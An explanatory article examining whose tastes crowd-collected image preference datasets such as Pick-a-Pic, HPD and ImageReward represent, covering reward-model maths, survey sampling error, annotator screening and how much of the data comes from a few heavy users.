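# Whose tastes do crowd-collected image preference datasets represent?

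## What is an image preference dataset, and why treat it as a survey?

Text-to-image generators are programs that turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers first train them on huge collections of captioned images. A generator can then draw a castle or a face, but this training doesn't show which of many possible castles people would prefer. To learn this, developers use an image preference dataset, which is a collection of human choices or ratings of images, most of them generated from prompts. The dataset usually consists of comparisons, each recording one choice between two images made for the same prompt. The people who choose are called raters, and they may be paid or unpaid. Developers use their choices to train a reward model, which scores any image, and then use the scores to tune, filter or rank generators.

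Two of the best-known collections, Pick-a-Pic and the Human Preference Dataset (HPD), date from 2023. Neither began with a list of people whose tastes it was meant to capture. Pick-a-Pic's preferences came entirely from volunteers who found a website.

### From one click to a generator

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web app where a visitor logs in with a Gmail or Discord account, types a prompt and sees two images. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes the app's instruction as "Click the image you personally prefer." The visitor clicks one or declares a tie. The app keeps the winner and replaces the loser with a new image, and the visitor chooses again, until they change the prompt. The *Pick-a-Pic* experiments used a version with 583,747 training comparisons from 37,523 prompts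 and 4,375 people, so a typical prompt produced a series of choices, all made by the person who wrote it.

Kirstain and colleagues then trained a reward model, PickScore, on these choices. It builds on CLIP, an existing model that converts texts and images into vectors of numbers. For a prompt $x$ and an image $y$, the score $s(x,y)$ is the inner product of the two vectors times a scaling constant. What links scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

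$$P(\text{image 1 preferred}) = \sigma(s_1 - s_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters. When the rater picks a winner $w$ over a loser $l$, the training loss for that comparison is

$$L = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. (For a tie, the target is a probability of one half for each image.)

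Suppose image 1 scores 21 and image 2 scores 20. The gap is 1, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers image 1 is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks image 1 and 1.31 if the rater picks image 2, in which case training narrows the gap or reverses it. Suppose 100 raters judge the same pair and 70 pick image 1. The average loss is smallest when the predicted probability is 0.70, the share of raters who picked image 1. That requires a gap of ln(70/30), or 0.85, which is the vote share expressed as log-odds.

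*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes a general model in which each annotator gives each option a private value, plus random noise, and picks whichever option seems higher at that moment. If the noise has a standard form, the Gumbel distribution, each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model then fits the win probability averaged over all annotators, so it describes the group rather than any individual.

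Pick-a-Pic differs from the textbook average in two ways. First, the app shows each pair of images only to the person who wrote the prompt, so the model pools choices across similar prompts and images. Second, the unit of data is a comparison rather than a person. Kirstain and colleagues weighted each comparison in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs, to keep a few prompts from dominating, but someone who wrote hundreds of prompts still counts hundreds of times.

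A single score also has a limit that changing the raters would not fix. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) object that Bradley-Terry forces preferences into one consistent order, whereas real choices can run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. They add that the assumption of a consistent order may fail across diverse groups.

Once trained, the reward model can score new images without further raters. Its simplest use is selecting among generated images. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts and kept the one with the highest PickScore for each prompt. Human annotators preferred it to a plain single output 71.4% of the time. They also used PickScore to rank 45 generator configurations, and its ranking correlated at 0.79 with one based on real users' choices. Mannering and colleagues list other current uses,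 including guiding generation, fine-tuning and filtering training data.

In fine-tuning, developers change the generator itself so that its images score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) lays out the derivation, which replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with a measure of how much more likely the tuned generator is to produce an image than the original generator was. Training then raises that measure for the preferred image relative to the rejected one. With either method, what the generator learns depends on which people chose between the images.

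### Old choices in new systems

Pick-a-Pic's images came from generators that are now several generations old, such as Stable Diffusion 2.1, but researchers still regularly use the choices people made between them. *Seeing Through Preferences* (Bansal, Srivastava and Karande, November 2026) calls Pick-a-Pic, HPD and a third dataset, ImageReward, the primary source of supervision for aligning image generators with preferences. It trains comparison models on the second versions of Pick-a-Pic and HPD, and its metrics include PickScore and HPSv2, the reward model that goes with HPD v2. In September, Lee and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 and tested on prompts from both Pick-a-Pic and HPD. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (October 2026) reports, among other results, a PickScore of 22.01 on the HPSv2 prompts, against 21.55 for an earlier method. *Personalize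 at Test Time* (2026) uses the first version of Pick-a-Pic to fit separate reward models to the 631 users with the most comparisons.

Some recent methods rely on the raters only indirectly. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) scored all the images in Pick-a-Pic v2 with PickScore and trained on the scores instead of the recorded choices. Hu and colleagues used only the prompts, generating eight new images for each. They had five automatic scorers, including PickScore and HPSv2, rank the images, then treated the best and worst as if a person had chosen between them.

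Both teams then also reported results in PickScore and HPSv2. This set-up can show that a method hits its target, and Wang and colleagues found gains on other measures too, including tests of whether the right objects appear in the image. But if the original raters had unusual tastes, a generator that moved toward those tastes would score higher on PickScore, and the score alone would not reveal the problem.

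### The survey inside the dataset

Calling such a score "human preference" makes a claim about a population. Cai and Li (2025) make this claim explicit in *Users as Annotators*, a paper about language models, where they say the probability in the preference model should be read as "the proportion of the whole human population" that prefers the first response. Opinion surveys estimate this kind of proportion.

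The survey analogy has limits, which Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) describe in *Position*. Survey respondents all answer the same fixed set of questions, while labelers judge one item after another and often choose when to stop. Pollsters want the percentage for each question, whereas model developers want patterns that carry over to unseen cases. Eckman and colleagues conclude that the labels on any single item need not mirror the population, but the dataset as a whole should represent the population's views. This seems right for image preferences. Developers don't need to know how the whole country would vote on one picture of a panda dressed as a scientist, but a systematic lean toward glossy pictures across half a million comparisons would be a problem.

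Survey researchers have terms to describe how such a lean arises. The target population is the set of people whose views the data should represent, and the sampling frame is the set of people the researchers could reach. Pennay (2014), in *Introducing the Total Survey Error framework*, traces the steps from the target population to the frame, then to the sample drawn, and then to the people who answer, and people can drop out at each step.

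The first link, between the target population and the frame, is coverage. A gap between the two is a coverage error, which becomes a coverage bias when the missing people differ from the rest. Bit by Bit's *Representation*, a section of a textbook on social research, gives the classic example of the *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 US presidential election, which reached people through telephone and car records. Telephones and cars were still fairly new, and the people in those records were wealthier than the electorate and more inclined to support Alf Landon, who lost. The closest thing Pick-a-Pic had to a frame was the audience of its announcements on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit.

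Image preference datasets and traditional surveys differ in how people come to take part. In a probability sample, as Bit by Bit's *Who to ask* defines it, every member of the target population has a known, nonzero chance of selection, and everyone selected responds. Real surveys seldom fully meet those conditions, since many people refuse. In a non-probability sample, the chances of selection aren't known to begin with. Volunteers are the usual example, and Mac-Stat's *Sampling*, a set of college statistics notes, puts product reviewers and callers to radio shows in this category. Nobody drew a sample for Pick-a-Pic. People saw a post and chose whether to follow the link, and those who followed it decided how long to stay. This self-selection determines both whether a person appears in the data and how often.

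Eckman and colleagues explain that self-selection biases results only when people's willingness to take part is related to their answers. A survey about health insurance that recruits in doctors' waiting rooms will overestimate how many people are insured. Their example for labeling is a cyclist annoyed by cars in the bike lane, who is more willing than most to label photographs of possible violations and also more likely to see a violation in them. The same could happen with image preferences, since a person who loves polished fantasy portraits has more reason to spend an evening on an image generator than a person who finds them tacky.

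### The wrong people and the wrong question

All of this concerns representation, or who answers. Surveys can also go wrong in measurement, which is about what the answers reveal about the people who gave them. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* treats the two as separate sources of error, and good sampling cannot make up for a bad question.

Annotators for different image preference datasets are asked different questions. According to a comparison by Mannering and colleagues, Pick-a-Pic annotators are asked for their personal preference, HPD annotators for a mix of aesthetic appeal, image quality and fit to the prompt, and annotators for the dataset behind ImageReward about fit, fidelity and harmlessness. To see whether wording matters, the researchers had 47 participants rank sets of four faces, all described as AI-generated although half were real photographs. One group ranked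 by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by "aesthetic preference". Among the real photographs, which should not differ much in fidelity, both groups tended to rank the more attractive face higher, and the tendency was stronger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). The sample is small, but the experiment isolates a tendency that even a perfectly representative group of annotators could show. It is a bias if the developer wants to measure image quality, but may be appropriate if the aim is to measure what people like to look at.

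Some answers may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often make up an answer on the spot without holding a real opinion, and that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine answers. In two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

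Plain carelessness is milder, and Cai and Li offer a simple model of it. If a share $p$ of the population prefers image 1, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ (between 0 and 1) picks it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

With $p$ at 64% and $\eta$ at one half, the recorded share falls to 57%. Random clicking shrinks the majority without reversing it, but an unrepresentative sample can reverse it.

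### Whose preference should the data stand for?

Whether a dataset draws on the wrong people depends on its target population, which developers rarely name. Eckman and colleagues note in a footnote that the target could be the people who use a model or the people it affects, but they leave the choice for later work. In a conference talk the following year, Eckman (2025) still listed "What population do we weight to?" among the questions that need research.

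An image preference dataset could aim to represent at least three populations. The first is the current users of image generators, who write the prompts and use the results. The second is everyone who will see the images in advertisements, on book covers and in social media feeds, most of whom never asked for them. Mannering and colleagues give a reason to care about this group. They found that tuning a generator toward preference scores made its faces more attractive and noticeably younger, and they cite research linking exposure to idealized faces with viewers' dissatisfaction with their own bodies. The third is all adults, which is the closest practical reading of "human preference", though it leaves open which countries to include.

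One dataset can represent the tastes of image generator users well and those of adults in general badly. Suppose 70% of AI art enthusiasts prefer a glossy version of a portrait to a plain one, compared with 40% of everybody else. If enthusiasts make up four-fifths of generator users but only a tenth of all adults, 64% of users and 43% of adults prefer the glossy version. A reward model that scores the glossy version higher then matches the preference of most users but not of most adults, even if every rater was careful and every question was well worded.

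Kirstain and colleagues argue that the person who writes a prompt is best placed to say which image comes closer to the picture in their mind, because the words may convey that picture only in part. A hired rater has only the words to go on and no stake in the result. As evidence, Kirstain and colleagues asked friends and colleagues, whom they call expert annotators, to predict the original users' choices. These outsiders scored 68.0% on a measure where random guessing scores 56.8%. Cai and Li likewise argue that chatbot users know their own questions best, but they warn that nobody controls the quality of users' judgments.

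That result shows that outsiders' choices are a poor substitute for users' own, but not why. The outsiders may not have known what the user intended, or they may have had different tastes. PickScore didn't have access to the user's intention either, yet it scored 70.5%, which hints that users shared some tastes a model could learn from their other choices. But with 500 test comparisons, its 2.5-point lead over the outsiders could be due to chance.

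The argument from intention is strongest on whether an image fits its prompt. It is much weaker on whether skin should look airbrushed or colors saturated, because the person who wrote the prompt has no more authority on those questions than the people who will see the picture. A developer who accepts current users as the target also still has to decide which users. Kirstain and colleagues thought a rival dataset, collected from one company's Discord channel, might reflect a more specific group of text-to-image users. The same doubt applies to people who answered a research team's posts in 2023.

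## Who rated the images in the main datasets?

Who rated the images in a well-known dataset depends mostly on where its builders recruited raters. Some teams collected votes from people who already used a photography site or an AI art channel, and others hired staff. One company sent its questions to phone users in 145 countries.

### Photographers and AI enthusiasts

The oldest ratings that still matter are of photographs in the Aesthetic Visual Analysis dataset (AVA), which computer vision researchers released in 2012. They copied it from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site where photographers enter themed contests and members score the entries. The members never agreed to this use. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the origins of AVA and two later datasets. They count 255,530 photographs in AVA with an average of 210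 ratings each, or about 54 million ratings in total. Fewer than a third of the world's people were online in those years, and Taylor and colleagues conclude that the scores probably reflect the tastes of Western photographers.

The members also judged each picture as an entry for its contest's theme, such as skyscapes, not simply on whether they liked it. A 6 in one contest therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a 6 in another. Contests with unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores.

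These old votes reached image generators through LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open training data. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that predicts how much people would say they like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. It learned from AVA and two smaller datasets. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, then trained it on about 600 million images that the predictor had scored 5 or higher. So the raters influenced which images went into the generator's training before anyone tuned it on preferences.

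Volunteers from AI art communities on the chat platform Discord rated the images in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, one of the smaller datasets. John David Pressman, then a researcher at the company Stability AI, shared a bot there that returned images for the volunteers' prompts, and they scored the images from 1 to 10. Biderman reports in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* that the dataset has over 238,000 images and 176,000 ratings, which the users agreed to release into the public domain. According to Taylor and colleagues, 294 people submitted the ratings, and a small group of them submitted most.

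In passages of the dataset's documentation that Taylor and colleagues quote, the developers call the participants largely WEIRD, a term from psychology that stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They describe them as "mostly open source AI developers and enthusiasts" and expect their feedback to "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". They admit that they took no survey and assumed that most participants lived in the United States and Europe. Their description is therefore a guess, though it deserves some trust because they knew the community.

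Guesses like this come to seem more certain as others repeat them. In *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, Caldas Vianna reports that the developer acknowledged that most votes came from WEIRD people, and spells out the W as "white". The developers wrote "Western", and they had no figures on race because they didn't survey the raters. The error doesn't affect the essay's main argument. Caldas Vianna points out that anyone may use the rating sites, but the people who do are mostly those already interested in synthetic images who know where to vote.

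The predictor's remaining source, LAION-Logos, is a set of logo images that 18 LAION volunteers scored so that the predictor could rate lettering. Taylor and colleagues had trouble finding the dataset, which they eventually located through an unlisted YouTube video, and found one sentence of documentation. They don't know who the 18 volunteers were but expect them to resemble the Simulacra volunteers.

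AVA has far more ratings than the other two datasets. But the predictor was trained on each image's average score, so a photograph rated by 210 people counts no more than a generated picture rated by one volunteer. The typical image in Simulacra and in LAION-Logos has one rating. Together, these two datasets supply 40% of the predictor's 428,632 training images, and at most 312 people rated them.

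Schuhmann, who founded LAION, also influenced the predictor in a way that no dataset records. Some versions had slightly lower prediction errors than the one LAION released, but Schuhmann explains that the released version ranked images in the most appealing way "in our subjective view".

### Users of image generators

The first version of the Human Preference Dataset, HPD v1, consists of choices people made while generating images, not ratings they were asked to give. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, downloaded the chat history of a channel on the Stable Foundation Discord server, where users sent prompts to a bot that ran Stable Diffusion. The bot usually replied with four images. When a user sent one back for refinement, the researchers' script recorded it as preferred and the others as rejected. The dataset contains 25,205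 choices by 2,659 users, an average of about 9.5 each, and no user made more than 267.

An advantage of these choices is that people made them for their own purposes, but they are harder to interpret than answers to a question. A user might send back the best image, or an unfinished one with more promise. A user who disliked all four images and gave up left no choice to record.

Wu and colleagues warn that the dataset represents the taste of a small portion of the world's people and may lean toward those active in that one channel. Many of the prompts came from experienced users who had learned which words get good results from Stable Diffusion. The dataset gives each user an anonymous ID but doesn't identify any groups by age or gender.

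Pick-a-Pic has more people and far more choices, with 6,394 users making 968,965 choices in the fullest count by Kirstain and colleagues. The team reached these users through several social networks instead of one channel, which probably made the group more varied, but reported no ages, genders or countries that could confirm it.

They did shape the group after people arrived, by banning users who ran several copies of the app at once, judged unreasonably fast, or generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable images. They also capped each user at 1,000 interactions, a limit they raised from time to time. The rules on speed and duplicate sessions protect the quality of the data. There are good reasons for the content rule too, but it removes people with particular interests, so the remaining users are slightly less representative of everyone who uses image generators.

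*ImageGem* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a newer dataset, shows that covering more users doesn't necessarily mean recording more users' opinions. It contains nearly five million images from Civitai, a site where people share generated images and home-made variants of image generators, and covers 57,245 users from September 2023 to January 2025. Visitors react to images with a thumbs-up, heart, laughing face or crying face, and the dataset records the totals. A crying face could mean that an image is bad or that it is moving.

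When Guo and colleagues tuned a generator on this material, they used HPSv2 scores rather than the reactions to choose the preferred images. They grouped images with similar prompts and paired high-scoring images with low-scoring ones. The images and prompts came from tens of thousands of Civitai users, but the preferences came indirectly from the few dozen contractors who rated HPD v2, the dataset used to train HPSv2.

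Public image arenas are websites that show visitors two images from unnamed generators and turn the votes into a leaderboard. They recruit in much the same way as Pick-a-Pic, with voters finding the site themselves and deciding how many votes to cast. We can't infer the voters' ages, countries or interests from a high vote total, so reading an arena's ranking as public opinion requires first finding out who votes there.

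### Hired raters

A team that hires its raters can find out who they are and give them all the same instructions. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked with a professional annotation company, whose annotators spent two months making 136,892 comparisons between images for 8,878 prompts written by real users. Xu and colleagues report that 95.8% of the annotators had at least a college-level education.

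Each annotator first scored a prompt's four to nine images on a seven-point scale for fit to the prompt, fidelity and overall quality, then sorted them into five slots from best to worst. One person handled each prompt, and an inspector checked the work. When the criteria conflicted, annotators followed a written guide, which in most cases put fidelity and harmlessness above fit to the prompt.

The guide also explains what counts as an error. An image of Spider-Man with more than two legs is incorrect, and so is an image of someone eating noodles by hand, because people eat noodles with utensils. The noodle rule is about table manners, and annotators who followed the guide had to mark down such an image regardless of their own opinion. The rankings therefore mix the annotators' tastes with the researchers' rules.

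*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest description of a paid team, the 57 contractors who worked on HPD v2. Fifty labeled images and seven checked the labels. There were 32 women and 25 men. Thirteen were 18 to 25 years old, 37 were 25 to 35, and only seven were 35 or above. Eight had a university education, 42 a college education and seven less than that. Thirty-five worked full time.

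The 57 people who worked on HPD v2 account for 798,090 comparisons, more than the combined total from the Pick-a-Pic users whose choices trained PickScore. In the training part of HPD v2, each set of four images went to one labeler, whose ranking yields six comparisons. If the 50 labelers had shared this work equally, each would have supplied about 12,900 comparisons.

Wu and colleagues describe the HPD v2 annotators inconsistently. In the text, they say the annotators have no special training in art and are "average annotators rather than experts", but in a table comparing datasets, they list them as "Expert". They use the same word for ImageReward's staff and list the raters of HPD v1 and Pick-a-Pic as Discord and web users, so "expert" seems to mean hired and trained. The word doesn't imply any knowledge of art, just as it didn't for the friends and colleagues who served as experts for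 Pick-a-Pic.

Under the HPD v2 instructions, labelers rank images based on both "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". Following this means guessing what other people like as well as reporting a personal preference. When looks and fit to the prompt conflict, labelers should favor a clearly better-looking image. In the guide's example, the prompt is for a cat with two horns, and a well-drawn cat with elf ears instead of horns ranks above a blurry, malformed cat.

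*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the annotators for HPD v3 are women and 89% are between 18 and 40, with the largest group (39%) aged 21 to 30. They include students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. They were asked to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities, then choose the image they preferred. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, far more than in HPD v2, where most comparisons had a single annotator.

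Ma and colleagues present the age profile as an advantage. They argue that such a team knows current trends and can capture the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". That comes close to naming a target population, one that is reasonable for a company that sells clothes or phones but much narrower than the "human preference" in the dataset's name.

HPD v3 also contains choices that nobody hired anyone to make. Ma and colleagues collected 331,955 images from Midjourney, a commercial generator whose users pick favorites on Discord. For the final training of their reward model, HPSv3, they went further and mixed several groups of raters:

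| Source of comparisons | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New HPD v3 annotations | 652,000 | 43% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 350,000 | 23% |
| HPD v2, filtered | 250,000 | 16% |
| Midjourney users | 150,000 | 10% |
| ImageReward | 120,000 | 8% |

About a third of the training pairs come from people who were using a generator for themselves, and the rest come from paid annotators. Ma and colleagues chose this mix for variety and accuracy, and its proportions don't match those of any population.

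### How screening favors conventional taste

For all three datasets with paid raters, researchers tested applicants by comparing their answers with other people's. For ImageReward, the researchers measured how well each applicant agreed with them and with the other annotators, and rejected those with low agreement. Applicants for HPD v2 ranked 300 groups of images, and the checkers looked at whether an applicant's favorites matched their own top choices. The team hired 61% of applicants. For HPD v3, 20 professional artists judged 600 pairs in advance, and an applicant had to match their answers on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs.

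Such a test reliably screens out people who don't look at the images. Someone who clicks at random has a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20. But a low score doesn't show whether an applicant was careless or was careful and has unusual taste.

Suppose half the applicants have conventional taste and agree with the artists on 85% of pairs, while the other half are just as careful but agree on only 65%. The conventional applicants would pass the entry test 83% of the time and the others 12% of the time, so 88% of the raters hired would have conventional taste. Ma and colleagues report that the artists' own answers converged at a rate of 80%. If this means that a typical artist gave the standard answer four times out of five, even a typical artist would fail the entry test 37% of the time.

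Wu and colleagues, who created HPD v2, write that preference has no fixed standard, and that they might still hire a labeler with a low score who could explain their choices well. This lets in some people with unusual taste, but only if the checkers find their reasons convincing.

Xu and colleagues screened ImageReward's annotators for agreement with the research team. The researchers agreed with one another on 71.2% of comparisons, and annotators agreed with researchers on 65.3%. For the test set used to compare models, the team selected again, taking 466 prompts from annotators who agreed with the researchers more than others did. A reward model that scores well on this test therefore predicts the preferences of people chosen twice for their agreement with the research team.

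Developers can also screen the image pairs. Ma and colleagues used a newly annotated pair to train HPSv3 only if the annotators' agreement gave it a confidence score of at least 95%. They wanted to avoid training on doubtful labels, which makes sense if annotators disagree because some were careless. But the filter also removes evidence of differences in taste if those are the reason for the disagreement.

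The size of the effect can be calculated for a simplified rule in which nine people drawn at random from the population judge each pair, and the developer keeps a pair only if at least eight of them agree. A pair on which 95% of the population agrees is kept 93% of the time. A pair that divides the population 60 to 40 is kept 7% of the time, and in 95% of those cases the recorded winner is the majority's favorite. The Bradley-Terry formula needs a score gap of 0.4 to fit a 60-40 split, but a gap of 2.9 to fit the records that are kept. HPSv3 allows for annotators' errors by giving each image a range of scores instead of a single number, but that cannot restore the pairs that the filter removed.

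AVA offers some evidence that a filter keeping only images people agree on would remove many unconventional ones. The dataset's creators kept all the votes for each photograph, so they could see which ones divided people. According to Taylor and colleagues, the divisive photographs tended to be unconventional, for instance in their use of new techniques.

Ma and colleagues treat agreement between annotators as a measure of quality and report that it rose from an average of 59.9% in HPD v2 to 76.5% in HPD v3. Stricter screening of annotators and easier comparisons may each explain part of the rise, but neither would make the annotators more representative. In HPD v2's test set, agreement ranged from 62% for some pairs of generators to 93% when Stable Diffusion 2.0 was compared with GLIDE, an older and much weaker system. HPD v3 adds excellent photographs and images from recent generators to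 images from old ones, so it probably has more one-sided comparisons.

### Phones in 145 countries

Rapidata, a company that sells human feedback, reaches people through mobile apps. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) used it to collect over two million votes on four image generators from 144,292 participants in 145 countries. Both authors work for Rapidata, and their paper also advertises the service. The paper ranks the generators and doesn't train a reward model, though it suggests using the method for training too.

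Participants gave about 15 votes each on average, in sessions of up to three tasks that took about 12 to 15 seconds. The app showed the questions in the language of the participant's phone. Participants answered separate questions about which image they preferred, which looked more plausible and which better matched the prompt. They saw the prompt only for the last question, so their preferences reflect only how the images looked.

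The attention checks are also less likely to exclude people with unusual taste than the entry tests for the paid datasets are. They use questions with an obvious correct answer, and people who answer too quickly have to wait five seconds. Both measures catch carelessness without requiring raters to agree with an artist or a researcher about which image is nicer.

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen say that their participants "reflect the world population" and call the benchmark truly representative, but their charts support a weaker claim. Compared with the world's population, the sample has too many people from Africa, somewhat too many from Europe, slightly too few from Asia and too few from North America. They play down the North American shortfall, arguing that the region is culturally close to Europe. That may be true, but a preference study should test whether Americans and Europeans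 like the same images.

Younger people are also overrepresented, which the authors expected from this kind of recruitment. Men and women appear in nearly equal numbers, but a large portion of participants chose another category or gave no answer. The missing answers make the true gender balance uncertain. For example, if 35% of a sample answered "woman", 35% answered "man" and 30% didn't answer, the true share of women could be anything from 35% to 65%.

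The comparison by continent is also very coarse. A sample could match Asia's share of the world population with participants from a single Asian country, or only from cities. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen acknowledge that grouping by continent hides such differences, and note that Rapidata can target particular countries or languages, which could correct some of the imbalance.

Even so, this sample probably represents the world's adults better than any other described here. People didn't have to seek out an image generator, which removes the filter that Caldas Vianna describes. But they needed a phone and an app that showed the questions, and they could ignore the questions. The sample is still a non-probability one, though its geographic coverage is better than the others'.

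### What is on record and what is guesswork

The next table lists what the builders of each dataset, or later researchers, have reported about the raters.

| Dataset | Source of raters | People | Task | Reported background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | Photography contest site | About 210 per photo | Score contest entries | Members of an English-language site |
| Simulacra | Discord bot | 294 | Score images from 1 to 10 | No survey; developers assumed mostly US and Europe |
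| LAION-Logos | LAION volunteers | 18 | Score images from 1 to 10 | Identity unclear |
| HPD v1 | Discord channel | 2,659 | Send one image back to the bot | Anonymous user IDs |
| Pick-a-Pic | Social media posts | 6,394 | Pick one of two, or a tie | Anonymous user IDs |
| ImageReward | Annotation company | One per prompt | Rank four to nine images | Education |
| HPD v2 | Contractors | 57 | Rank groups of images | Gender, age, education, working hours |
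| HPD v3 (paid part) | Screened annotators | 9 to 19 per pair | Pick one of two | Gender, age, examples of occupations |
| Rapidata | Mobile apps | 144,292 | Pick one of two | Location, self-reported age and gender |

Of these datasets, only Rapidata's has figures on where its raters live. For some of the others, we can guess from incidental details. The HPD v2 contractors earned 20 yuan an hour, or 25 as checkers, and their guide included a warning that machine translation may garble names in the prompts. They probably lived in mainland China and read the prompts in Chinese. Pick-a-Pic relied on social networks and login services that are all blocked in mainland China, so probably few of its users lived there.

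If both guesses are right, the common complaint that these datasets reflect Western taste applies much more to the volunteers than to the contractors. Reward models also become harder to compare. PickScore and HPSv2 may score an image differently because their raters came from different countries, but also because one group wrote its own prompts and the other followed a guide.

The published descriptions contain no figures showing that the Discord and Pick-a-Pic users were mostly young men, though they may well have been. Where the paid raters' gender is reported, women are a small majority. The imbalance in age is clearer. At most 11% of the HPD v3 annotators were over 40, and only seven of the 57 HPD v2 annotators were 35 or older, so older adults' tastes have little weight in either dataset.

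For the volunteer datasets, these gaps are hard to fill afterwards. An anonymous ID lets researchers count how many choices a person made, but it doesn't show that person's age group or country. Even complete demographic records wouldn't distinguish a 30-year-old who posts fantasy portraits on Discord every evening from one who has never opened an image generator. The reported backgrounds cover gender, age, education and place, but none of the datasets includes a measure of each rater's interest in AI images, which is probably what drew most of the volunteers.

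## How much of the data comes from a few heavy users?

A heavy user is a rater who supplies far more comparisons or ratings than the typical rater. The clearest published figure comes from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, the Discord collection that helped train LAION's aesthetic predictor. Taylor and colleagues found that the 50 most active of its 294 raters gave 87.4% of the roughly 176,000 ratings. Those 50 averaged about 3,100 ratings each, and the other 244 averaged about 90.

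The typical image had only one rating, so there was usually no other user's rating to balance a heavy user's score. If the 50 heavy users spread their ratings over the images much as the others did, they set the scores for about 30% of the images the predictor learned from.

To compare datasets, it helps to express concentration as an effective number of raters, which is the number of equally active raters that would give the same concentration. If rater $i$ supplies a share $s_i$ of the data, the effective number is

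$$R = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If ten raters are equally active, each supplies a 0.1 share of the data, the squared shares add up to 0.1, and $R$, the reciprocal of that sum, is 10. If one of the ten supplies 91% of the data and the others 1% each, $R$ falls to 1.2.

For Simulacra, only the totals for the two groups are known. $R$ is highest if everyone within a group was equally active, which gives

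$$R \le \frac{1}{0.874^2/50 + 0.126^2/244} \approx 65$$

The 294 raters therefore count as at most about 65, and as fewer if a handful of the 50 did most of the work.

A few heavy users often contribute most of the data on sites that rely on volunteers. *The Wisdom of the Few?* (Lorince, Zorowitz and colleagues, 2015) studied people who add descriptive tags to music on Last.fm, photos on Flickr and bookmarks on Delicious. Fewer than 7% of the taggers on Last.fm made 80% of the tags, compared with about 12% on Flickr and 16% on Delicious. Simulacra is about as lopsided, with 17% of the raters giving 87% of the ratings.

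### What is known about Pick-a-Pic

The usual evidence of concentration in Pick-a-Pic is about how often prompts repeat. Wu and colleagues report that prompts repeated more than 50 times make up 4.7% of its unique prompts but 34.9% of its examples. In the version with 583,747 training comparisons, that works out to roughly 1,800 prompts averaging about 115 comparisons each, while the remaining prompts average about 11.

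These figures don't show how much any one person contributed. Several people may have typed the same short prompt, and a heavy user may have written hundreds of prompts without using any of them many times. The mean of 133 comparisons per user doesn't show this either, because it would be the same however the comparisons were divided among the 4,375 users.

Nobody seems to have published the number of comparisons per user, although anyone could compute it. *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) lists an anonymous user ID among the fields released for every comparison, so the count would take a few lines of code. In *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models*, Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025) regrouped the second version of Pick-a-Pic by user ID and kept 2,267 users for training, but they don't describe how unequal those users' activity was.

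Two other papers contain enough detail to set limits on the share that comes from heavy users. *Personalize at Test Time* selected the 631 users with the most pairs in the training data and set aside 50 pairs from each for testing. That left 66 of them with only 11 to 20 pairs, so the least active of the 631 had at most 70 pairs to begin with, and nobody outside the group had more. The other 3,744 users therefore made at most 262,080 comparisons, which leaves at least 55% for the 631, who are 14% of all users. That minimum would be somewhat lower if the paper left out ties. The real share is probably well above 55%, since few of the other users are likely to have come close to 70 pairs.

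*PAL* (2024), a paper on reward models that learn several tastes at once, examines 234 users who made choices in both the training and test data and gave more than 50 labels, excluding ties. The most active of them, whom the paper calls "the first 50 users", supplied 116,031 training comparisons. Because the paper also splits the 234 into two groups, it is unclear whether this means 50 people altogether or 50 in each group. Either way, between 50 and 100 people, or 1% to 2% of all users, supplied at least a fifth of the training data.

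If Pick-a-Pic had 50 of these heavy users, its effective number of raters is at most about 1,070, and the heavy users made about 2,300 comparisons each on average. If it had 100, the figures are about 1,830 and 1,160. Both averages exceed the original limit of 1,000 interactions, so Kirstain and colleagues probably let the heaviest users contribute a larger share of the data when they raised that limit.

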